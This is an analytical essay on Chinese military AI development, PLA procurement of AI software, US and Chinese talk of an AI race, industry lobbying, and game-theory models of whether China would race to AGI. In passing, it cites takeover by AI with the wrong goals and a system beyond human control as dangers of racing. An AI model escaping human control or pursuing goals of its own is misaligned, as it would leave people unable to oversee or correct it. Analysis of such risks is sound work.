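Chinese military texts divide modernisation into three overlapping stages. In "mechanization", an army acquires modern weapons in large numbers. "Informatization" connects those weapons through networks, so they produce and share data. "Intelligentization" (*zhinenghua*, 智能化) adds AI to analyse the data and run some of the weapons automatically. "Intelligentized warfare" is the usual English term for war fought this way.

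Much of the writing is about the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. For example, a satellite image, a radar return and a drone's video might each give a partial view of an enemy warship. Software that combined the three could identify the ship, track it, suggest a weapon and a moment to fire, and then assess the damage from new images. Staff officers can do all this by hand, but faster software could let a military fire before its enemy does.

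In his speech to the 2017 Party Congress, Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization. The 2019 defence white paper also covered it, and the five-year plan for 2021–2025 called for the military to develop all three stages together. These texts carry far more authority than any journal article but give very little detail. In the CSET study *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) noted that the PLA had published no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and thought the definitions were deliberately vague. Individual officers have been blunter about the aim. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors.

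### What defence authors worry about

Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, then focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry engineers and researchers 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. The other 11 listed other affiliations or none. Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead.

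| Area | Problems the authors describe | Remedies some of them propose |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Some records exist only on paper; China has not fought a war for over four decades, so it has little combat data | Simulated data; algorithms that learn from few examples; partnerships with commercial firms |
| Networks | Intruders could tamper with algorithms or training data; links struggle to carry drone video | More resilient networks and stricter access controls |
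| Trust | Users cannot see why a system recommends an action; systems may fail in unfamiliar conditions | Restrictions and caution in using military AI |
| Sensors | Chinese sensors are well below the best foreign ones | State funding for manufacturers; large numbers of sensors to make up for low quality |

Some of these authors had reasons to exaggerate. The complaint about sensors came from the vice chairman of a sensor-industry alliance, who then asked for an industrial policy that would fund companies like those he represents. Others had reasons to hold back, because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. Bresnick therefore treated recommendations as signs of weakness even when an author admitted no problem. This is sensible but will sometimes mislead, because engineers everywhere recommend more research in their own field. Many authors also lacked access to secret programmes,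 so their articles are better evidence of what Chinese specialists discuss than of what the PLA can do.

Wang and colleagues at RAND reviewed a more recent sample of over 100 articles from 16 journals and state media, published between January 2024 and July 2025, though they could read only summaries of some. Writers still complained about data, and had also begun to worry about hallucinations, officers who don't understand AI, and "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the software selects. The RAND team found conceptual discussion of faster decisions and cooperation between machines, two of the main promises of intelligentized warfare, but no evidence that AI was being used for either. They found more reports of units using AI for logistics.

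The two studies seem to conflict over the risk of war. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites feared that military AI could encourage pre-emptive strikes and make escalation harder to control, though they still seemed to favour building it. Wang and colleagues found little on escalation or uncontrolled AI. The samples are very different, so this doesn't show that the PLA had stopped worrying. Bresnick included papers on strategic stability, ethics and law. The 16 journals in the RAND study have titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, and their contributors have little reason to write about how wars start. RAND suggests other possible reasons, including that the PLA keeps such discussion in classified journals or leaves it to civilians.

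In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) reviewed over 370 articles from the Chinese military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, and found both high expectations of AI and concern about malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation.

### What the military buys

Purchases are harder to dismiss than statements. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines Beijing's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work, known as military-civil fusion. The researchers collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The notices list 1,560 winners, and the researchers looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

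State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing PLA ties still took 11 of the top 15 places on the list. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. Some probably have state ties they don't advertise. Buying also increased. The PLA published 1,249 award notices between May and December 2024, up 20% from 1,039 in the same months of 2023 (McFaul and colleagues give 16%).

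The sums are small. The 2,090 notices that state a value total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. DeepSeek raised roughly 14 times that total in a single funding round in 2026. In 2021, CSET judged that the PLA was investing roughly as much in AI as the US military, but equal spending would be weak evidence about whether either military was pursuing AGI.

Award notices show who gets paid but often give little detail about the product, so Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years, in which the PLA tells potential bidders what it wants. They used a language model to translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves. The PLA asked for software to recognise submarines from sonar, work out satellites' orbits, predict social unrest from news and social media,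 and make deepfakes from a library of video, audio, images and text gathered from open sources. In one request, it asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once.

Many of these projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. Several target American strengths, especially submarines and satellites. Others address a weakness within the PLA, which has long complained that some of its officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make their own operational decisions. The PLA hopes that decision-support software will help, and it would want such software whatever the Americans were doing.

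Neither dataset includes classified documents, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, though the PLA certainly buys them. A military AGI project would almost certainly be secret too, so we can infer almost nothing from its absence from public tenders. The requests also don't show whether anyone delivered a working product. Other researchers cannot easily check the findings, because the documents are no longer online and the team chose not to cite them individually.

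The contracts do show one way civilian progress matters to the military. A company that improves its chatbot to win customers may also be improving a tool for military planners. Probasco and colleagues found evidence that the PLA uses Chinese language models trained on American chips and wants advanced American-designed chips of its own. Business Standard's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight* reports that it is unclear which models the PLA uses.

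### Does any military text link war to AGI?

At least one Chinese military article discusses AGI. On 21 January 2025, *PLA Daily* published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), and an English translation later appeared on LessWrong. Both authors work at the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

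Rong and Hu expect AGI to speed up science and technology, which they think would change war far more than improvements to existing weapons alone. They also argue for haste on the grounds that if AGI favours the attacker, the best defence is to strike first, which gives each side more reason to fear the other. They want the PLA to treat AGI as a priority, to study it "so as not to fall behind", and to guard against a surprise attack by an adversary that has it.

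This is the closest any of these military texts comes to the logic of a race. But the article presents the incentive to strike first as a danger, and it doesn't propose that China build AGI before the United States. Much of the article gives reasons for caution, including the possibility that people could not control a system more intelligent than themselves. It concludes that AI must stay under human oversight.

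The translator argues that Rong and Hu must mean AGI in the ambitious sense, because they spell out *tongyong rengong zhineng* once and then use the English letters "AGI". An editor's note supports this reading by describing AGI as human-level intelligence. But Rong and Hu also call large language models "a representative form of AGI" and write about AGI's rapid development as though it already existed, so some of what they say about AGI may be about chatbots.

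It is also an ordinary signed article in a discussion column, and the translator found no follow-up. PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 moved towards practical matters such as using DeepSeek's models and buying equipment. This fits the RAND team's finding that most of the PLA's AI research is about weapons, cooperation between weapons and kill chains. A senior military scholar has thought seriously about AGI and war, and the PLA's newspaper printed the result, but this doesn't mean the PLA has a policy on AGI.

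The evidence of military competition is much stronger. In *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, Liu reports that a *PLA Daily* commentary called the US-Israeli campaign against Iran a "turning point" for AI-driven warfare and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster. The commentary explicitly treats a rival's success as a reason to hurry. But it concerns the use of AI in military operations, where a country that falls behind can later catch up. Because this competition has no finish line, it is not a race under the strict definition.

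### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much, since neither leader is likely to want a machine to make that decision. The agreement included no way to check compliance, and it did not cover software that might warn a leader of an attack or recommend a response. Some of the Chinese authors Bresnick read had worried about those uses because nobody can fully explain how such software reaches its conclusions. In September 2026 the two countries still disagreed about how to control AI in military systems, including nuclear ones, according to The Standard's *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference*.

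China made a broader promise in February 2026, at an international summit on military AI in Spain. Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry said China would not engage in an AI arms race with other countries, Taiwan's United Daily News reports. In the same sentence, he said China would advance military intelligentization in line with its security needs and worldwide trends in military affairs. Because the US military strongly influences those trends, this wording leaves China free to keep pace with it. Thirty-five of the 85 countries present, but not China or the United States, signed a non-binding declaration on testing, clear chains of command and human responsibility for AI weapons.

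Chinese defence officials called for human control of military AI throughout the year. In March a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that all relevant weapons must remain under human control and that giving algorithms power over life and death risked "technological runaway", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. He was criticising the Pentagon, which had reportedly demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI. In May Meng Xiangqing, who led China's delegation to a security conference in Singapore, said that China opposed lethal intelligent weapons without human control and would support a binding international agreement "when conditions are mature", according to Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*. China has submitted a position paper on military AI under a UN weapons convention, but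 Meng's condition lets Beijing decide when to accept binding limits.

All of these statements had foreign audiences, but PLA soldiers have read something similar. In January 2025, the month Rong and Hu's article appeared, *PLA Daily* said that AI should guide human decisions on the battlefield, not replace them, according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025). Commanders also have a practical reason to agree, because the PLA's own researchers keep warning that AI systems are unreliable.

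The PLA's purchases challenge that principle more than its speeches do. The military wants AI mainly to shorten the time between seeing a target and hitting it, which leaves people less time to question the machine's advice. An officer directing 80 aircraft at once could have the authority to approve each strike without having time to judge any of them.

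## Who describes AI as a race, in Washington and in Beijing?

American officials say openly that they are racing China in AI, while Chinese leaders rarely describe AI as a race in public. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and wrote in its first sentence that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "speed wins". Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

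One possible reason Chinese leaders talk less about a race is that they are not in one, and that Americans who stand to profit from the idea have invented it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk and governance, has argued this in several papers. Another possibility is that Chinese leaders feel the same rivalry but have a different goal, or that they share the goal and say less about it.

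### Which race does Washington mean?

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples of politicians from both American parties describing AI as a race. Republican senator Ted Cruz wants to beat China through innovation, without burdening developers with European-style rules. The Democrats' Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, warns that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

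These speakers seldom say what the winner gets. The Action Plan says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". By the strict definition, these officials were describing a contest for customers and influence rather than a race, because it has no finish line.

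Other Americans do mean a race to AGI. Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, traces this view to 2021 and 2022, when policy specialists who had worried about the misuse of advanced AI in general began to worry about China in particular. They feared that an authoritarian state might reach AGI first and use it as a strategic tool. The chip controls of October 2022 followed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that AI may soon "alter the balance of power among nations" and that there is only a limited time to set the terms of the competition.

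So Washington's talk of a race is a poor guide to who is racing to AGI. Counting every American mention of a "race" as a call for AGI, while discounting Chinese talk of leadership because it did not mention AGI, would exaggerate the difference between the two countries.

### The "dangerous fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh's best-known paper on the subject, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes more of its argument, which is that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the actual race to AGI is between companies based mainly in the United States.

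Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke developed the case in a 2025 article in The Wire China, arguing that most of China's influential policy advisers see current AI methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI, and that the top leaders have not made AGI a national target. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to beat one another to it. They warn of Chinese AGI when they want more power stations, an end to state-level regulation or access to copyrighted data. OpenAI wrote that without such access, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI".

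This argument combines a claim about China with a claim about American lobbying, and each needs its own evidence. Companies can profit from a warning whether or not it is true. If they exaggerated the Chinese threat to avoid regulation, they would be unreliable sources, but that would not show what Beijing intends.

### Did the lobbying work?

*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 preprint by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines the lobbying. Liu presents much of the same material in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. She draws on newspaper advertisements, company submissions, testimony to Congress, campaign spending and the careers of officials, going back to 2017.

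| Year | Who | Claim about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to intelligence officials | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, to the Senate | Restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead | Light regulation after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal |
| 2024 | A website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | California's AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
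| 2025 | OpenAI, commenting on the planned AI Action Plan | More than 30 mentions, with China invoked in every proposal | Data centres, government customers, looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | A political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz | Some policies would help China gain "global AI superiority" | Sympathetic candidates in office |

This is good evidence that companies repeatedly used the race story for their own ends, though Liu allows that some of them believed it. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* similarly calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms".

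The evidence that the story of a race changed policy is much weaker. One of the officials who looked into Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the day before Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling him that America "must win the AI war". David Sacks then used the race to justify the revocation, citing DeepSeek's R1, which was released the day Trump revoked the order, as proof that Trump had been right.

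Companies may also have talked about China because officials already cared about it. Liu dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when Beijing published its national plan, and says defence circles noticed immediately. In 2019 the Secretary of Defense urged technology companies to work with the military because of China's ambitions. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

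*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analysed the themes of the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024, comes closer to showing influence. Industry witnesses linked American values to lightly regulated AI development, and several senators then made the same link. But the order of speakers can't show whether a senator learned an argument at the hearing or already held it.

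Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China falls further behind. Nvidia calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both the Biden and Trump administrations talked about the race, but Biden's acted more like Anthropic's ally and Trump's more like Nvidia's. The people in office and their business ties explain that reversal better than talk of a race does. Such talk doesn't always help companies avoid rules, either. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that the race also gives the government a reason to review and even license American AI, because it turns a commercial product into a security matter.

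The evidence better supports the more modest claim that talk of a race makes some policies hard to propose, even when it does not determine which of the others is chosen. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the Meta-funded American Edge Project said that American lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

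To its credit, Liu's article names Open Philanthropy among the funders whose grantees shaped Biden's chip policy, and discloses that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder. But Liu's examples are all of people who mentioned China. Measuring what those mentions achieved would require comparing them with similar lobbying that left China out.

### The "AI cold war" in academic writing

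*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, examines how scholars view such language. They trace the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in *Wired*. They searched two academic databases for the phrase and reviewed 62 publications up to 2024, then added government and think-tank documents found through the academic publications' references.

Writers who accept the phrase mostly rely on what political scientists call securitisation, presenting something as so serious a threat to the nation that it justifies exceptional measures. They point out that most AI has military as well as civilian uses, and that both governments are investing in the military ones. Critics reply that the phrase exaggerates China's abilities and helps technology firms and defence contractors win money and avoid regulation. They also say it has harmed joint research, Chinese-American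 scientists and talks on governing AI.

He and Heeks find that different groups present AI as a security issue in the two countries. In the United States, the critics mostly blame companies and security agencies that want something from the government for this. In China, according to a 2022 study by Zeng, the central government presents AI this way to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. This finding complicates the claim that only Americans promote the rivalry.

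The review is a limited guide to expert opinion. A scholar who thinks the competition is real might well write about an "AI race" and never use the phrase "AI cold war", while someone who wants to attack Cold War thinking has good reason to use it. The review also gives no count of how many of the 62 publications take each side.

Some of the critics' evidence about Chinese abilities is now outdated. One 2024 source listed 61 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones. An index of government readiness for AI ranked China 23rd that year, but the index was never a good measure of who could build a frontier model. As He and Heeks themselves note, DeepSeek's R1 reopened the question of China's abilities.

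### What the Chinese models of 2026 change

After Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot released Kimi K3, another article in The Wire China said the models had caused "yet another 'shock'" to people who thought Chinese laboratories were not focused on the frontier. It said the fault lay with analysts who had taken Beijing's interest in deployment as a sign that China was "not AGI-pilled".

The charge is fair against anyone who described Chinese companies that way. It also weakens the claim that only American companies are racing to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng and Tang Jie want AGI, their models are some months behind the best, and DeepSeek reportedly raised money because it was alarmed by an American model. If competition among American laboratories counts as a race, it is hard to see why competition from these Chinese companies should not. Liu stresses how little such companies spend, comparing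 the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. DeepSeek's later funding round has made that contrast less extreme.

The charge is less fair to what Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke said about the state. They argued that China's leadership had not made AGI a priority or started a central project, and a strong model from a private company does not refute that. Liu's observation that the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute also still holds. Her reading of *tongyong rengong zhineng* as general-purpose AI is harder to defend since the 2026 five-year plan.

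The law professors Arbel and Tokson offer another explanation of why Chinese models are so good, which doesn't depend on Chinese motives. They argue that AI knowledge leaks to competitors, so a leader who speeds up can speed them up too. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret. But the release showed rivals that the approach worked and was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek published R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads can last for decades in fields such as advanced chip-making equipment, which depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. They also concede that AI which improves itself could create a lasting lead, though they expect diminishing returns. If they are right about leaks, some of the "shock" of 2026 came from how fast American companies had moved.

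### How Chinese officials and scholars talk about rivalry

Chinese texts often express rivalry. A writer may want China to lead, to catch up, to break out of American restrictions or to reach AGI first. Only the last of these goals describes a race in the strict sense, and the same distinction applies to American writers.

| Call | In Washington | In Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | The Action Plan's "global dominance" | Xi in 2018 on taking the "high ground" |
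| Catch up | Wang's warning to Congress that China was outspending America on AI | The 2017 plan's goal of matching the most advanced countries by 2020 |
| Contain, or resist containment | Chip controls | Complaints about a "cold war mentality"; self-reliance in chips |
| Reach AGI first | A congressional commission's call for a new Manhattan Project | Nothing known in an authoritative text |

Most official Chinese rivalry language belongs in the first row. At the 2018 Politburo study session, Xi told officials to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* translates it, and in April 2025 he again wanted China to win the advantage. Gao Wen, the professor who lectured at that session, has called AI a "commanding height" of competition between great powers. Chinese military lawmakers and experts quoted by He and Heeks describe AI-enabled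 combat abilities as "a focal point in major power competition".

Lenin used "commanding heights" for the industries that a socialist state had to control. The image comes from the battlefield, where an army wants to take a hill before its enemy does, so the phrase carries some urgency. But Chinese planners also use it for industrial applications of AI. Gao's words show that he sees AI as a contest between states, but we can't tell from them alone which kind of AI would win it. He also works in the field, so he benefits if the leadership agrees with him.

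Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's promise to avoid "unrestrained international competition" is consistent with Gao's remarks, though it sounds like the opposite. Ding did not rule out all competition, and he did not say what restraint China would accept. Foreigners are mistaken to quote only Ding to show that China is peaceful, or only Gao to show that it is racing.

When Chinese officials and state media address foreigners, they more often complain about American behaviour than say they want to win. Beijing has described talk of a new Cold War as an "attack and smear" campaign by some American politicians. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (August 2026) mocked the idea that Beijing was behind local opposition to American data centres, and its headline accused Washington of blaming China while distilling Chinese models. This language is hostile, but it is meant to discredit American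 restrictions and accusations.

### A Chinese plan for winning

*China's AI Strategy*, an essay by Di Dongsheng published in Chinese in September 2025, is much more combative. Di teaches international relations at Renmin University in Beijing and often meets officials from the planning commission and the foreign ministry. He compares the American pursuit of AGI to a Daoist's quest for immortality, and writes that Americans both fear that China will reach AGI first and hope to beat China by reaching it themselves. He doubts that anyone will reach it, and thinks AI may keep improving without ever making the breakthrough that Silicon Valley expects. He also predicts that the American AI bubble will burst during the 2026–2030 plan period.

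Di still wants China to win. He bases his plan on Mao's civil war strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the communists built strength in rural areas before taking on the cities. Chinese companies would give their models away or sell them cheaply in developing countries, while American companies kept theirs closed. The state would help with subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure. Di recommends a "land-grabbing" mentality and would accept losses to gain markets. He expects supremacy in AI to depend on talent and on data from billions of users.

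This is a professor's essay, so it is weak evidence of policy. Di wrote that Chinese companies uniformly choose open models, but Alibaba has since kept some of its best models closed, and the ministries' draft export rules would require licences for the strongest ones. American policy may also partly explain the open releases. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that restricted access to chips and uncertain access to American models may have increased the value of models that anyone can run and adapt.

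The essay shows that a Chinese writer can be aggressive about beating America while regarding AGI as a fantasy. His idea of victory resembles David Sacks's. Both men want the rest of the world to run on their own country's technology, which does not require AGI.

### Absent, differently aimed or less public?

Race language also appears in China. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* says that a zero-sum view of technology competition is pervasive in both Beijing and Washington, but that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like. Chen Yixin named American models as threats in his essay, and Xi has talked about gaining the initiative since 2018.

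The two sides seem to differ mostly in what they want to win. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in written testimony that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole were more focused on "several different AI races" than on AGI. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, speaks of a single race in which America needs "a decisive lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Beijing's economic planners usually compare AI to the steam engine and to electricity, which countries competed over without any one of them winning. They make the comparison in a *People's Daily* article that Liu cites.

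Some of the difference probably also comes from how openly each side argues its case. American politicians have to win votes, and American companies have to persuade legislators, so both have reason to raise the alarm in public. Chinese companies lobby in private, and China's leaders settle their arguments in private too. We would therefore hear more about a race from Washington even if people in both capitals held the same beliefs.

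But secrecy can't easily explain why calls to reach AGI first are missing altogether. If Zeng is right, Chinese leaders use the language of security to set provinces, companies and scientists to work, and they have to do much of that in public. They did it for chips, in the five-year plan's most forceful language. Leaders who wanted the whole country to hurry towards AGI would probably have said so in similar terms. A small secret project would not need a public campaign, so their silence is weaker evidence against one.

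## What gives China reasons to race or to hold back?

China's leaders may have reasons to race even if they never call for a race. Those reasons depend on what China would gain by reaching AGI first, what it would lose by coming second, and what its leaders expect the Americans to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, is a way to analyze how these factors combine. The payoffs below are illustrative, and they simplify by treating each country as a single decision-maker.

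### A race between two players

Suppose that China and the United States must each either race to AGI or hold back.

| | US holds back | US races |
|---|---|---|
| China holds back | 4 each | China 0, US 3 |
| China races | China 3, US 0 | 2 each |

Neither country wants to race for its own sake, since each gets 4 if both hold back and only 3 if it races alone. But a country that holds back while the other races gets nothing, so China's best choice depends on *p*, the probability that the United States will hold back. China's expected payoff is 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better only if *p* is above 2/3. If Beijing put the chance of American restraint at 60%, it would race, even though both countries would be better off if neither did. Economists call this an assurance game.

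If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A country that races gets 5 instead of 4 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races, so racing is always the better choice. Both countries therefore race and get 2, though each would get 4 if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute this structure to people who favour racing to AGI, using slightly different numbers ranked in the same order. They reject it, partly because they think winning is worth less than those people assume, and partly because a country's own behaviour affects whether its rival races.

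In the assurance game, the two sides only have to convince each other that they will hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side would cheat even if it trusted the other completely, so an agreement needs inspections and penalties.

### The case for following

Both games assume that a country gets nothing if it holds back while its rival races. China might do better than that by letting its companies develop AI at a commercial pace, learning from the American leaders and concentrating on using the results.

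We can represent this by changing two of China's payoffs in the assurance game. Its payoff from racing is 1.5 lower because it is short of good chips, and its payoff from following a racing rival is 1 instead of 0.

| China's choice | US holds back | US races |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |

China now does better by following than by racing, whatever the United States does. This would still be true if the prize for racing alone rose to 5, since China would keep only 3.5 of it.

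Neither change alone would make following better than racing for China if its rival races. With only the extra cost, China would get 0.5 by racing and 0 by following. With only the higher payoff for following, it would get 2 by racing and 1 by following. China does better by following a racing rival if the extra cost and the payoff for following add up to more than 2.

American policies therefore have opposing effects on China's incentives. Chip controls make racing more expensive, which favours following, but stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models makes following less rewarding. If the follower's payoff fell back to 0, China would do better to race when the United States is racing. The same would be true if Huawei's chips improved enough to cut the extra cost from 1.5 to 0.5.

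### What bears on each number

The lone racer's payoff depends mostly on whether AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that the United States could get one soon. He points out that the country failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. Whether or not these arguments are right, China's choice depends on what its leaders believe. Their plans and speeches contain little sign that they expect such an advantage, which fits a payoff of 3 better than one of 5.

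There is better evidence that China's leaders fear being on the losing side. They do not have to believe in superintelligence to worry about depending on a country that has already cut off their supply of the best chips. After Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Beijing believes Washington will use any lead against it, it has more reason to race because falling behind would do it more harm.

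The extra cost of racing is the easiest number to defend. Chan explains that Chinese chip factories cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, so they use older machines to print the same layer in several passes. This spoils more chips and raises the cost of each. He told Congress that the United States would have the decisive advantage in a race to AGI that depended only on compute. That gives China little reason to choose such a race. But its chipmakers hope to raise advanced production from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years, and racing will become cheaper if they succeed.

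Chinese companies have also shown that following the leader can work, by staying within months of the frontier on far less compute. Following also sacrifices little economic growth, because a factory loses very little by getting a better model seven months late. And a follower can publish its model weights to win users while revealing little that the leader doesn't already know. But these advantages shrink as Chinese models improve, because Chinese companies have less to copy and reveal more when they publish. The advantages could vanish if AI began to improve itself quickly, because a seven-month lag might then become impossible to close.

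The gap between 4 for mutual restraint and 2 for a mutual race depends on how dangerous a race would be. The dangers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list include a takeover by AI with the wrong goals and a preventive war, in which one country attacks to stop another from getting AGI. Because China is behind, it might be tempted to attack if the United States were about to succeed, and it might be attacked if it caught up.

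The Party's interest in control gives China reasons both to keep up and to hold back. The Party has reason to fear an AI that obeys nobody, which favours restraint, and reason to avoid relying on American models, which favours keeping up. Racing would also mean giving a few private laboratories an unusual amount of money, chips and freedom, and the Party has been wary of powerful technology companies since at least 2020.

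The remaining factor is the probability of American restraint. Even while agreeing to AI talks in September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Beijing is very unlikely to put the chance of restraint above two in three. If it doesn't, China should be racing in both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma. The Chinese state does not appear to be racing, so the follower's version fits its behaviour better. Its leaders may also not see AGI as a prize that somebody is about to win.

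### Several races instead of one

Chan, who wrote the Brookings commentary on China's multiple AI races, is more specific about what following involves. He thinks Chinese policymakers and companies are mostly competing on efficiency, adoption and physical products.

To save computing, Chinese laboratories favour "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also designed ways to reduce the computing needed for attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others. Alibaba stores each number in its models in only four bits, which saves memory but can make the answers worse. American companies use similar methods, but Chan says they matter more to Chinese laboratories because compute is so scarce.

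Developers now build more new models on Chinese base models than on American ones, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. For AI in physical products, China can draw on its suppliers of batteries, sensors and electric vehicles. Embodied AI is also a main target of a new $138 billion state venture fund.

Chan's description is useful, but it doesn't show that China has turned away from AGI. A laboratory short of chips would work on efficiency whether it wanted AGI or a cheap chatbot. Chan himself attributes China's priorities partly to shortages of compute and capital, which could ease. He also told Congress that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. That is too strong, because the five-year plan published the month before included an instruction for officials to explore paths to AGI. It would have been safer to say that AGI is not their main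 goal.

China may not be winning all of these contests either. Chan notes that Waymo and Tesla lead in self-driving. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that surveys contradict one another on whether AI adoption is further along in China or America. If adoption disappointed Beijing, the case for following would weaken, because a follower benefits mainly from putting AI to use.

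None of these contests is a race in the strict sense, because a country can fall behind in them for years and recover.

### Does China react to American moves?

A Chinese policy that follows an American breakthrough may already have been in preparation, so timing alone is weak evidence of a reaction. The evidence is stronger if the policy's content matches the breakthrough, if earlier Chinese plans do not explain the policy, and if the people involved gave the breakthrough as their reason.

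The Chinese government had already made AI a priority before AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, though the match may have made Chinese leaders more ambitious. In July 2015, the State Council included AI among the eleven priorities of its Internet Plus programme. Several ministries issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, probably too soon after the match to have written it in response. The State Council published its national AI plan in July 2017, and the plan's opening passage on foreign competition is consistent with a reaction to AlphaGo.

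The evidence of a reaction is clearer for ChatGPT. Within six months of its release, the Politburo endorsed general AI and the Beijing city government backed teams training large models, and both moves concerned the kind of system ChatGPT had made famous. The softer chatbot rules are harder to interpret, because the weak economy may also have been a reason for them. The leadership clearly reacted to ChatGPT, but with encouragement and scattered support rather than a central project.

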